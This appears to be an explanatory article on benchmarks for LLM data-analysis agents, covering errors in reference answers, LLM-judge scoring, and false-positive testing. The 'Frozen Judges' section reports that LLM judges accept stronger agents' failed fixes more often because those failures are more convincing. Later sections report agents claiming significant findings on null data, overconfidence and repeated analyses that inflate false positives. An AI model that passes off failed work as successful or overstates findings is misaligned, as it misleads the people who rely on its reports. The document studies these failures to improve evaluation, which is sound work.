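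InsightEval, the corrected version, also contains errors. Human reviewers rated 93.5% of it as correct and 95% as coherent, meaning that the insights were consistent with one another. Yet two of the reference lists that Zhu and colleagues print as examples have obvious problems.

The first list, in which David Loo reports far more incidents than any other caller, also includes the insight that every caller, including Loo, reported exactly 125. These claims contradict each other, yet an agent could match a reference insight with either one. Counting the rows for each caller would show which claim to delete.

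The other list concerns managers in an IT department. Six of its ten insights restate the finding that Ed Gompf has many more people reporting to him than Mariano Maury. One of them gives Gompf's 76 as "304% more" than Maury's 25, when it is 204% more. Another is supposed to predict next month's numbers but contains no forecast. InsightEval's insights are less repetitive than InsightBench's when measured by average similarity of wording (0.05 against 0.16), but an average over the whole benchmark can easily miss repetition within one list.

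### Using failed runs to find more errors

Nie and colleagues reviewed every DAEval and QRData question by hand, correcting typing errors and rounding instructions. They removed a QRData question in which two of the three options were "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain", and a DAEval question that required a p-value but had none in its reference answer. Models rarely solved DAEval questions without the data, so faults like these probably account for most of the 76 questions removed from DAEval.

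This kind of review finds missing and contradictory answers more easily than answers that depend on a debatable reading of the task. In one DAEval task on a passenger list, the agent must delete every row with no cabin number, then replace missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". Qwen3-Coder calculated the median from the full list and got 28, but the reference answer is 36, the median after deleting the rows. The authors attribute the difference to a failure to follow instructions, but the agent's reading of "all passengers" is at least as natural as theirs.

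DSBio used a stronger check. One expert wrote each task and its solution, and another tried to solve it from the question and data alone. DSBio accepted the task only if their answers matched and the analysis was demanding enough. This should catch most mistakes in calculation, but two experts can share an assumption that the question doesn't mention. One DSBio task is to compare gene activity in blood and lung cells, although the dataset has no cells labelled as blood. Qwen3-Coder used lymph node cells instead and got 0.1761. The reference answer, 0.0668, uses spleen cells, which DSBio describes as a common substitute for blood. The agent should have reported the substitution. But a careful analyst might have declined to answer, and the benchmark would have marked that wrong too.

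Cases like this make the paper's failure analysis harder to interpret. The best model on DSBio, Kimi K2, scored only 43.3%, compared with 63.7% on the cleaned QRData and 92.8% on the cleaned DAEval. The researchers examined 50 failed runs from each of four models and attributed 85% to 96% of the DSBio failures to a poor grasp of the subject or its specialised tools. On the general tasks, most failures came from weak statistics or planning. Some of the biology errors are clearly the agent's fault. For instance, GPT-5.1 compared two types of breast cell using columns that recorded their subtypes and ignored the column that gave the main cell type.

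But all five categories for classifying failures place the fault with the agent. None covers a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question, even though these problems are most likely to turn up in failed runs, because a correct answer fails whenever the reference is wrong. Adding a category for them would let builders use the same 50 runs to check the benchmark as well as the models. They could start with tasks on which several strong agents agree with one another but not with the reference, and have an analyst who hasn't seen either answer redo the analysis.

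## Scoring findings written in free text

Even when a benchmark's reference answers are right, a judge has to decide whether an agent has found them. InsightBench has about five reference insights per dataset. The agent AgentPoirot writes fifteen of its own, and hardly any match the reference wording. The scoring method makes a large difference. On the same ten datasets, AgentPoirot with GPT-4o scored 0.57 or 0.43, depending on how the judge paired its insights with the reference ones.

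### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in words between the agent's text and the reference. Precision is the share of the agent's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's text. The usual score is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

Scoring by matching words works badly for insights because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One reference insight is "The time to resolution of incidents is increasing over time". An agent that wrote "decreasing" instead of "increasing" would match nine of the ten words and score 0.90, despite being wrong. AgentPoirot's actual answer is correct and also gives the size of the rise, but it scores 0.38 because only eight of its 32 words match.

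ROUGE-1 can also rank agents in the wrong order. With GPT-4o, Pandas Agent scored 0.35 on ROUGE-1 and AgentPoirot scored 0.32, while the LLM judge gave them 0.54 and 0.60. Sahu and colleagues prefer the judge because earlier research found that ROUGE and similar measures don't agree well with human preferences.

### Asking a model to compare two sentences

InsightBench uses Llama 3 70B as its judge. The scoring method, LLaMA-3-Eval, is a variant of G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 to rate the quality of a text. Sahu and colleagues switched to Llama 3 because it involves no OpenAI fees and its weights stay the same, whereas OpenAI updates its models from time to time.

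The judge is prompted to act as a high school teacher marking a student's answer. It rates the agent's insight against the reference insight from 1 to 10, where 10 means that they are the same. The prompt doesn't define a 4 or a 7, so the judge has to decide how much to deduct for a missing figure, the wrong department or the wrong direction. The published scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

The judge also doesn't receive the data. If the reference insight is only that resolution times are rising, an agent that invents the figures could get the same rating as one that calculates them correctly.

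One published example shows how arbitrary the ratings can be. The reference insight was that asset costs are "significantly higher" in the HR department. The agent reported an average of $4,874 there and $1,967 elsewhere, and called the difference significant. The judge gave the agent's answer 0.81, explaining that it used "significant" in a general sense instead of a statistical one. But the word has the same general sense in the reference insight. This explanation may not be the real reason for the deduction, because the normal scoring prompt forbids explanations, so it must have come from a different request.

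### Pairing the insights

To score a dataset, Sahu and colleagues take each reference insight, find the agent's insight that matches it best, and average the ratings of these best matches:

insight recall = (1 ÷ |GT|) × Σ<sub>gt ∈ GT</sub> max<sub>a ∈ A</sub> M(gt, a)

Here GT is the list of reference insights, A is the agent's list, and M is the judge's rating. The paper prints "argmax", which must be an error for "max", because argmax would return the best-matching insight instead of its rating. The benchmark score is the average over all 100 datasets. The judge separately compares the agent's summary with the reference summary.

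Rating every pairing of fifteen agent insights with five reference insights takes 75 ratings per dataset. The paper also tests an alternative that needs fewer ratings, called many-to-many matching. The judge receives both lists at once, picks the best partner for each reference insight, and then rates only those pairs. The paper also repeats the original method with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model running AgentPoirot | GPT-4o judge | Llama 3 judge | Llama 3 judge, many-to-many |
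|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Llama 3 gave slightly higher scores than GPT-4o but ranked the agents in almost the same order. There is no clear sign of bias towards the agent built on Llama 3, which it scored 0.05 higher than GPT-4o did, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 higher for the other agents. The paper concludes that Llama 3 is a good alternative to GPT-4o for scoring.

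That is reasonable for ranking these four agents, but the test used only the first ten datasets, all about incident management. The agents also fall into two pairs with nearly equal scores, so a fairly crude judge could reproduce the order. Two judges can agree on average scores while disagreeing about individual insights, and they can make the same mistakes. A comparison with human ratings of the same insights would be much stronger evidence.

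Many-to-many matching lowered every score by 0.14 to 0.16 because the judge often picked a poor match. One reference insight was that an employee called Fred Luddy receives far more incidents than others. The judge matched it to a statement that the network team had 310 incidents, although the agent's list contained a much better match, that Luddy had handled 385.

Rating every pair avoids this problem, but taking the maximum lets an agent that has found nothing raise its score by writing more. If the judge's ratings of irrelevant insights are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of five ratings will average about 0.32 and the best of fifteen about 0.37.

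### What recall alone rewards

The formula doesn't count the agent's unmatched insights, so a long report has an advantage even with a perfect judge. Suppose a dataset has four reference insights and the judge decides only whether each one has a match.

| | Insights reported | Reference insights matched | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
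| Agent B | 15 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

B has higher recall, but A has a clearly higher F1 score because it has only two insights that are not on the list, while B has eleven.

Which ranking is better depends on whether B's eleven extra insights are true and useful. If they are false, a manager who relies on B's report could make bad decisions, but recall does not count false insights. If they are true and useful, B is probably the better analyst, but its F1 score is lower because the reference list omits them. Precision measures the share of a report's insights that match the reference list, which equals the share that are true only if the list is complete.

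Adding a precision score to InsightBench without changing anything else would also make agents look inaccurate, mainly because of how many insights the scaffold is set to produce. AgentPoirot produces fifteen per dataset, while the benchmark has an average of 4.75 reference insights per dataset. Each reference insight matches at most one of the fifteen, so average precision could not exceed about 0.32.

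### InsightEval's precision and F1

Zhu and colleagues adopted precision and F1 for InsightEval, which has ten reference insights per dataset. Their recall formula is the same as InsightBench's. Precision reverses the direction of the search, taking each of the agent's insights and finding the reference insight that matches it best:

insight precision = (1 ÷ |I|) × Σ<sub>i ∈ I</sub> max<sub>gt ∈ GT</sub> S(i, gt)

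Here, I is the agent's list and S is the average rating from two judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives the judges' scores, with an F1 calculated from ROUGE-1 in the last column.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 with ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
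| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ReAct (GPT-4o) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| CodeGen (GPT-4o) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| DeepResearchAgent (GPT-4o) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Pandas Agent (GPT-4o) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| AgentPoirot (GPT-4o) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| AgentPoirot (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AgentPoirot (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

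AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the highest scores from the judges but scored well below Pandas Agent on ROUGE-1. The models on their own, which worked from a written description of the table and could not run code, still scored about 0.34, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

DeepResearchAgent's result is more worrying. This web search tool can't read data files, so it also received written descriptions, yet its F1 was slightly higher than that of Pandas Agent, which queries the table directly. The descriptions may have contained many of the expected findings, or the judges may have rated plausible statements highly even when no analysis supported them. Either way, an F1 of 0.51 doesn't show that an agent can analyse data.

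Precision was higher than recall for every agent. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents repeat the findings they are confident about instead of reporting a wider range. Their example about IT managers supports this. They count nine of AgentPoirot's twelve insights as matches, for a precision of 0.75, but seven of the nine restate the imbalance between Ed Gompf and Mariano Maury. The other two restate that IT managers have more people reporting to them than managers elsewhere.

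Because the reference list repeats itself, AgentPoirot needed only two distinct findings to match nine of the ten reference insights, a recall of 0.90. Precision doesn't solve the problem, because an agent also raises its precision by repeating an insight that is on the reference list. A better scoring method would group equivalent insights in both the agent's list and the reference list before counting matches.

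The experiment also can't show whether precision discourages long reports, because every agent had to produce the same number of insights. Testing this would require letting agents choose how much to report.

### The comparison with human experts

Zhu and colleagues asked ten experts to score a sample of 30 items and compared their scores with recall and F1. For every agent, F1 was higher than recall and closer to the experts' score. They conclude that F1 reflects an agent's ability to discover insights better than recall does.

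The evidence for this is weak. F1 lies between precision and recall, and precision was higher than recall, so F1 had to be higher than recall too. If the experts were simply more generous than the judges, any higher number would have come closer to their scores, even recall plus a constant, and precision might have come closer than F1.

It would be more useful to check whether the experts and the judges give high ratings to the same insights. The judges' agreement with the experts could then be compared with the experts' agreement with one another, since a judge can't be expected to agree with two experts who often disagree about whether an insight matches.

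### Whether the novelty score checks the data

InsightEval's novelty score gives credit for unlisted insights that at least two of its three voting models accept. An insight counts as listed, and skips the vote, if its best match has a rating above 5 out of 10. The formula is

novelty = (M + δC) ÷ (M + N)

M is the number of insights that match the list, N is the number that don't, and C is how many of those N pass the vote. Setting δ to 0 gives the score before the vote, and setting it to 1 gives the score after it. If an agent reports twelve insights, of which eight match the list and three of the other four pass, the vote raises its score from 8/12 (0.67) to 11/12 (0.92).

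The name is misleading because M counts insights that were expected. An agent that reported only listed findings would score 1.00 for novelty without discovering anything. AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this. Zhu and colleagues describe it as having higher novelty on the easiest tasks, but its score on those tasks was 0.958 both before and after the vote, so no new insight had passed the vote. The share of insights that are new and accepted, C ÷ (M + N), would be a better measure.

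The larger problem is that the published procedure never checks the insights against the data. The voters can use the schema to reject a claim about a column that doesn't exist, but they can't recount rows. One of AgentPoirot's unmatched insights was that 1.94% of IT employees have no manager. A voter without the rows couldn't tell whether the correct figure was 1.94% or 19.4%.

A majority vote among three voters doesn't help if they all lack the same information. Suppose each has a 70% chance of accepting a false but plausible claim. Even if they decide independently, the chance that at least two accept it is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or about 78%, compared with 70% for a single voter.

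Researchers could test how serious this is by collecting true insights that aren't on the list, changing a figure or reversing a direction in each to make a false copy, and having the models vote on both versions. If the models accept the false copies nearly as often as the true ones, the vote measures plausibility rather than truth. Researchers could then fix this by giving the models the data file and having them run code to check each claim before they judge whether it is worth reporting.

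### Scoring a hypothesis in parts

A single similarity rating doesn't show which part of an insight is wrong. *DiscoveryBench* separately compares the context, variables and relationship that make up each hypothesis. GPT-4 first splits the agent's answer and the reference answer into sub-hypotheses, each with its own context. It then pairs sub-hypotheses whose contexts match and compares the variables and relationship within each pair.

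The Hypothesis Matching Score, or HMS, is

HMS = context F1 × average of (variable F1 × relationship score)

where the average covers the matched pairs. Context F1 measures how well the two sets of contexts match, and variable F1 does the same for the variables. The relationship scores 100 if it is the same, 50 if the agent's version is broader but includes the right one, and 0 otherwise. The final score is out of 100.

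In the college-completion task, for example, the reference finding is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect for women. If GPT-4 treats this as one sub-hypothesis about the whole dataset, with status, sex and degree completion as the variables, some possible answers would score as follows.

| Agent's answer | Context F1 | Variable F1 | Relationship | HMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is larger for women. | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
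| The effect differs between women and men. | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| The effect is larger for women after allowing for family size. | 1 | 0.86 | 100 | 86 |
| The effect is larger for women, but among city students it is the same for both. | 0.67 | 1 | 100 | 67 |
| The effect is larger for men. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third answer, three of the agent's four variables are in the reference, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. In the fourth, the agent adds a second context that the reference doesn't have, which lowers context F1 to 0.67.

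The score penalises a reversed direction, which barely changes ROUGE-1, and makes it easy to see why an answer lost marks. But its parts are multiplied together, so a zero for any part makes the whole score zero. For the best model on the real tasks, the context score and the combined score for variables and relationships were both above zero in only 44.2% of cases. An average HMS of 25 therefore doesn't mean that an agent typically gets a quarter of each hypothesis right.

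The method also depends heavily on how GPT-4 divides up each sentence. It could treat "for women" as a context, or sex as a variable. In one example, *DiscoveryBench* does both, putting men under 20 in the context and listing gender and age among the variables. GPT-4 splits the reference hypothesis and the agent's hypothesis independently, so it might divide the reference into separate claims about women and men but treat the agent's equivalent answer as one claim about everybody. The contexts would then not match, and a correct answer would score zero.

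The relationship score is also open to disagreement. The reference answer includes the sizes of the two effects. The judge's prompt ranks relationships from general to specific, for example from "positive relationship" to "positive AND linear", but has no rule for answers that leave out figures. An agent that reports only that the effect is larger for women could get 100 or 50.

### Testing a judge with known answers

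The easiest way to test a judge is to have it score the reference answers against themselves. If the scores average less than full marks, an agent with perfect answers could presumably lose the same number of points.

Scaling up every agent's score would be a poor way to correct for this, because the errors may not be spread evenly across tasks. An average of 90 out of 100 on 20 tasks could mean that the judge deducted 10 points from every answer, or that it gave full marks to 18 and zero to two. In the second case, the judge's scores would be fair for most agents on the 18 tasks and useless on the other two. A better correction would be to find those two tasks and fix the reference answers or the prompt.

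Copies test only whether the judge recognises a correct answer. Altered versions of the same reference insights can test the rest at little cost:

- A reworded version should score about as high as the original.
- A version with the direction reversed should score close to zero.
- A version with a wrong figure should lose a predictable number of points.
- A true insight about an unrelated column should score low, however well written it is.

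### Fitting a judge to human ratings

Another approach is to adjust the judge until it agrees with people. In *AGENTADA*, Abaskohi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) did this with SCORER, a judge they built to evaluate the agent AgentAda, which looks up suitable methods in a library of 74 analytical skills. SCORER compares two analyses with each other, rather than with reference insights, on criteria such as depth, coherence and relevance to the goal. It then picks a winner, a tie or neither.

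The researchers first had people compare AgentAda with a version that lacked the skill library, on 100 datasets. Three annotators with a background in data analysis reviewed each batch. They then split the ratings 70/30 and used the larger part to improve SCORER's prompt. An optimiser called TextGrad repeatedly rewrote the prompt, without changing the model's weights, to reduce the mean squared error (the average squared difference between SCORER's scores and the human ones).

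The final validation error was 0.4, which Abaskohi and colleagues describe as strong alignment with human judgment. That depends on the scale, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how the four possible verdicts were converted into numbers. If a win counted as 1, a loss as −1 and everything else as 0, the human results imply that a judge that always gave the average score would have an error of about 0.58, so 0.4 would be a moderate improvement.

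The human ratings were consistent across raters. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.77 for coherence to 0.88 for depth. The ratings are therefore a good target for SCORER, at least for these criteria.

On depth of analysis, annotators preferred the version with skills in 49% of comparisons and the version without in 28%. On the full benchmark of 700 examples, SCORER's figures were 50% and 25%. These similar totals don't show that SCORER and the annotators chose the same analyses, though the paper treats them as further validation. Two judges who chose at random with these frequencies would agree only about 36% of the time.

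The researchers then used SCORER to compare AgentAda with other agents. It judged AgentAda's analysis deeper than AgentPoirot's in 60% of cases, and AgentPoirot's deeper in 20%. The human ratings had covered only the two versions of AgentAda, so nobody had checked whether SCORER judges AgentPoirot's writing as people would. None of the criteria covers whether the findings are true, so an analysis can be rated deep, coherent and relevant even if its numbers are wrong.

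### Errors that depend on the agent

Fitting a judge to one agent's output is safe only if the judge makes similar mistakes with other agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether this holds for agents that write code, serve customers or use websites. The main study covered 35 coding agents and 250 software problems. Three judges, including GPT-6 Sol, read each problem and the agent's proposed fix and decided whether the fix worked. The study checked their verdicts against automated tests.

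For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol as judge accepted 40% of the fixes that failed the tests, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66%. On comparable problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half, apparently because stronger agents produce more convincing failures.

The judge's errors can make an agent's score rise when the agent has not improved. Suppose two versions of an agent both succeed on half their tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes from each. If it accepts 40% of the old version's failures, the old version scores 65%. If the new version's failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 60% of them, the new version scores 75%.

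Li found similar cases in practice. When one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent received a new scaffold and configuration, its success rate in the tests fell by 0.4 points, well within chance. Two judges, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, scored the same change as gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Of 60 combinations of judge and version change, 32 had detectable errors of this kind. The judges still put the full set of agents in roughly the right order, so the problem matters most when two agents are close in performance.

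Correcting the scores with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Keeping the judge's weights fixed, as InsightBench does, doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's output still changes.

These results don't transfer directly to data analysis. InsightBench's judge has a reference insight to compare with, while the coding judges had to decide without one whether a fix was correct. InsightBench's ratings may therefore depend less on how convincing an agent sounds. SCORER and InsightEval's novelty vote assess claims without a reference answer, so they are closer to the situation Li studied and more likely to be swayed by a convincing answer.

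The safest remedy is to have people check a sample of every agent's insights, on the same datasets and without knowing which agent wrote them. The sample should include both insights the judge accepted and ones it rejected. It may need to be large, because the judge's verdicts add little once people have checked the sample. In simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the verified results narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

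## Testing agents on weak trends and on data with none

A benchmark also needs null datasets, in which the relationship being tested is absent. If every incident table in a benchmark contained a planted rise in resolution times, an agent that always reported a rise would be right every time, and its score would not distinguish it from an agent that reads the data.

An agent's *detection rate* is the share of datasets with a real effect in which it reports that effect, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of null datasets in which it reports one anyway. If a builder generates 100 tables in which resolution times rise slightly and 100 in which they stay level, the first set is used to calculate the detection rate and the second the false-positive rate.

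| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Rising tables in which it reports a rise | 98 | 70 |
| Level tables in which it reports a rise | 60 | 5 |
| Share of its reports that are right | 62% | 93% |

On a benchmark with only the rising tables, A would rank far ahead because it detects 98% of the rises and B detects 70%. But A's false-positive rate is 60% and B's is 5%, so a manager has much better reason to act on a report from B. The difference grows when real trends are rare. If only one table in ten had a rise, A's reports would be right 15% of the time and B's 61%.

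The false-positive rate also differs from the share of an agent's findings that are false. A's false-positive rate is 60% however many tables contain a trend, but the share of its findings that are false depends on the proportion of tables that do (38% in the table above, 85% if one table in ten contains a trend). Researchers publish both figures, and they are easy to confuse.

### InsightBench's trend-strength experiment

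Sahu and colleagues tested how obvious a trend has to be before AgentPoirot reports it. They took one incident dataset, in which resolution times grow with the opening date, and varied the slope from −0.1 to 0.9. They included negative slopes to see whether agents would report a rise that wasn't there. A trend counted as found if the LLM judge gave the agent's best match a score above 0.5.

At slopes above 0.1, AgentPoirot found the trend every time with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, about half the time with Llama 3 70B, and even less often with GPT-3.5 Turbo. No model found it at slopes below 0.1, including negative slopes. Sahu and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent did not produce false positives.

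That conclusion is too broad, because the judge looked for only one claim, that resolution times increase. An agent would have to get a clear trend backwards to make that claim about a table with falling times. It could have invented a link between priority and category without the experiment recording a false positive. A falling trend also gives the agent something true to report, so only a slope of zero tests what happens when there is nothing to find, and it does so only for the trend in resolution times.

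Negative slopes also cause a practical problem. If the generator applies the published rule as printed, a slope of −0.1 reduces the resolution time from one day to zero by day 10, and to about −35 days by the end of a year. Incidents would then close before they open, which is a fault in the data, and a good agent should report that instead of a trend.

The failures at slopes below 0.1 are also hard to interpret. If the slopes went up in steps of 0.1, the only ones below 0.1 were 0 and −0.1, and at those slopes there was no rise to find.

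### How weak a trend should be

The published rule includes no random variation, so even a slope of 0.01 would put every incident on a perfectly straight line. Real resolution times vary much more. Suppose that 500 incidents are spread evenly over 365 days and that their resolution times vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 20 days. The opening dates then have a standard deviation of 365 ÷ √12, or about 105 days, and the standard error of the estimated slope is

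20 ÷ (√500 × 105) ≈ 0.0085

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically differs from the true slope by chance. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate is statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The last column below shows how often this would happen.

| Slope | Change over the year (days) | Slope in standard errors | Tables in which the test reports a trend |
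|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 0.02 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 65% |
| 0.03 | 11 | 3.5 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 12 | Almost 100% |

A slope of 0.1 is about 12 standard errors from zero, so anyone who fitted a line would find it. InsightBench's experiment therefore measured whether agents checked how resolution times changed and described what they saw. That is useful to know, but it reveals little about how agents handle weak trends. With this much variation, slopes between 0.005 and 0.03 would be far more informative. Each slope would need many tables, because the result from a single table could easily be misleading.

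A perfect detection rate at these slopes would be a bad sign, because most tables with a slope of 0.01 don't contain enough evidence of a rise. An agent that reported a rise in 90% of them would almost certainly also report one in many of the level tables.

### Searching for signals in simulated returns

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured both rates for agents that try to forecast investment returns. Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. It had to build a forecasting model and decide whether the model would beat the *expanding historical mean*, a forecast that averages all returns so far. The agent could make up to 40 calls to run code and log the models it tried. It could also stop and report that it had found no predictability.

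In each sample, at most one of the eight series had an effect on returns, and the strongest effect explained only 1% of the variation in returns. In 110 of the 350 samples, none of the series had an effect. Four agents analysed all the samples.

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on each of the eight series and on the average return over the previous 12 months. The tests used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when an analyst runs more tests.

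| | False-positive rate, 110 null samples | Detection rate, 80 samples with the strongest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Regression test with correction | 8% | 56% |

The regression test should have had a false-positive rate of about 5%, but its rate was 8%, at least partly because these null samples were unusually misleading. In a subset of 80 samples, at least one series looked significant before correction for multiple tests 51% of the time, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation. The agents' false-positive rates are probably somewhat inflated for the same reason. Terra's rate on that subset was 42%, not far below the 51% that an analyst would get by testing every series at the 5% level without the correction.

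Opus and Terra detected more real signals than the regression test, but they also accepted weaker evidence. To separate skill from leniency, Liu relaxed the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, then compared detection rates. When Liu used new simulated samples to set the relaxed threshold, Opus and Sol were each 10 percentage points behind the test and Terra was 3 behind. When Liu used the agents' own samples, Opus was 6 points ahead, Sol 1 behind and Terra 11 ahead. All six differences are within their margins of error, so there is no clear sign that these three agents were better or worse than the test. Qwen3-32B was clearly worse by either method. Its 44% detection rate was hardly above its 40% false-positive rate on the comparable null samples, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling whether a sample contained a signal.

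This comparison is demanding for the agents because the only real signal was a straight-line relationship with one of the supplied series, which is what the regression test checks for. An agent that was good at finding curves or combinations of variables could not demonstrate that skill here.

In another respect the scoring was generous, because it counted a positive verdict as a detection whenever the sample contained a real predictor, even if the agent had picked a different series. Since Opus reported success in about a third of the samples with no predictor, some of the detections in its 74% were probably based on the wrong series.

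The agents were also overconfident. After a positive verdict, Opus gave its model an average 59% chance of beating the historical mean over the next 360 months, but 41% of these models did. The figures were 69% and 48% for Sol, 66% and 35% for Terra, and 54% and 8% for Qwen3-32B. False findings are only part of the reason, because a real but weak predictor can also lose to the historical mean over 360 months.

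When Liu repeated 40 of the samples, two runs of the same agent on the same data reached different verdicts 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. This variation can average out over a hundred samples, but it can change the verdict someone gets from running an agent once on one dataset.

### Telling the agent how much evidence it needs

The original instructions didn't specify a significance level, so the agents broke no rule by accepting weak evidence. Liu then added a sentence telling them to predict success only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every model they had tried. The agents could choose which test to use. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the added sentence, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime, so their figures without it differ slightly from those above.

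| | False positives without the rule | False positives with it | Detection without the rule | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

In the null samples, 100 verdicts changed from positive to negative and none changed the other way. The agents evidently could apply a stricter standard but didn't do so unprompted.

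The number of signals missed as a result varied widely between models. Opus detected 45% of the signals, about what the regression test would detect with a similar false-positive rate (39%). Sol and Terra seem to have become more cautious than the sentence required. A regression test with a 1% false-positive rate would have detected 25% of the signals, while Sol detected 6% and Terra 15%. Sol's actual false-positive rate could be well below 1%, though, which would make that comparison too harsh on Sol.

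If a benchmark published only false-positive rates, Sol would look best with the rule, at 0%, but an agent that never reported anything would also score 0%. A ranking based on both rates still depends on how much evidence each agent considers sufficient, so a benchmark should specify the required level of evidence in the prompt, run each agent at several levels, or take the decision away from the agent.

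Liu applied a fixed test to the agents' forecasts for the 360 later months, which the agents had never seen. This kept false positives at or below 5%, but for the three commercial agents it detected only 25% to 28% of the strongest signals. Strict testing on limited fresh data will miss many weak effects, whoever does the analysis.

### Trying several analyses on the same outcomes

An agent can produce false findings by choosing among analyses after seeing their results, even when a fixed rule decides what counts as significant. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated experiments on real records, including Amazon reviews and Formula 1 results. The researchers assigned an imaginary treatment at random and gave it no effect. Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments for a product team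 that wanted to know whether the effect was significant.

The models could adjust for differences between the two groups, such as how much each customer had bought before. They had ten rounds to revise this adjustment and saw the estimated effect and p-value each time. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.) The 95% confidence interval that a model chose to report excluded zero in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, compared with an expected 5%.

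Ten independent attempts would have raised the rate to 40%. The actual rate was much lower, presumably because all ten analyses used the same people and outcomes, so changing the adjustment moved the estimate only a little. It was also lower than most of the rates in Liu's study, where the agents chose the standard of evidence as well as the analysis.

He and colleagues then split each experiment into ten batches and made the models commit to an analysis of each batch before seeing its outcomes, so those outcomes could influence only the analysis of later batches. This reduced the average false-positive rate across the eleven models from 11.1% to 6.8%. The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, had a rate of 7.5%.

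Comparing 11.1% with the nominal 5% therefore overstates the harm from repeated analysis, which added about 3.6 points to the rate of the first analyses. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the remaining 2.5 points if all eleven models worked on the same 240 random assignments, because the standard error for 240 experiments is about 1.4 points.

### Shuffling real data

Simulations like these need data for which the right answer is known. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, offer a method for real datasets, where the right answer may be unknown. They shuffle each column separately, so each column keeps its values but the values in a row no longer belong together. Any relationship an agent reports in the shuffled table is false or due to chance.

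They tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark based on published research questions. The agent answered each question with a number from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes. It analysed both the real and the shuffled version of each dataset 100 times, 20 times with each of five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic labels such as "feature1"
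- swapping the names between columns but leaving the column descriptions alone
- opening the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes
- opening it with a strong belief that the answer is no

A dataset passes the *Yes check* if the agent's average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It passes the *Overlap check* if the agent's answers on the real and shuffled data overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate and 1 means they are distributed identically.

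| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
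| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
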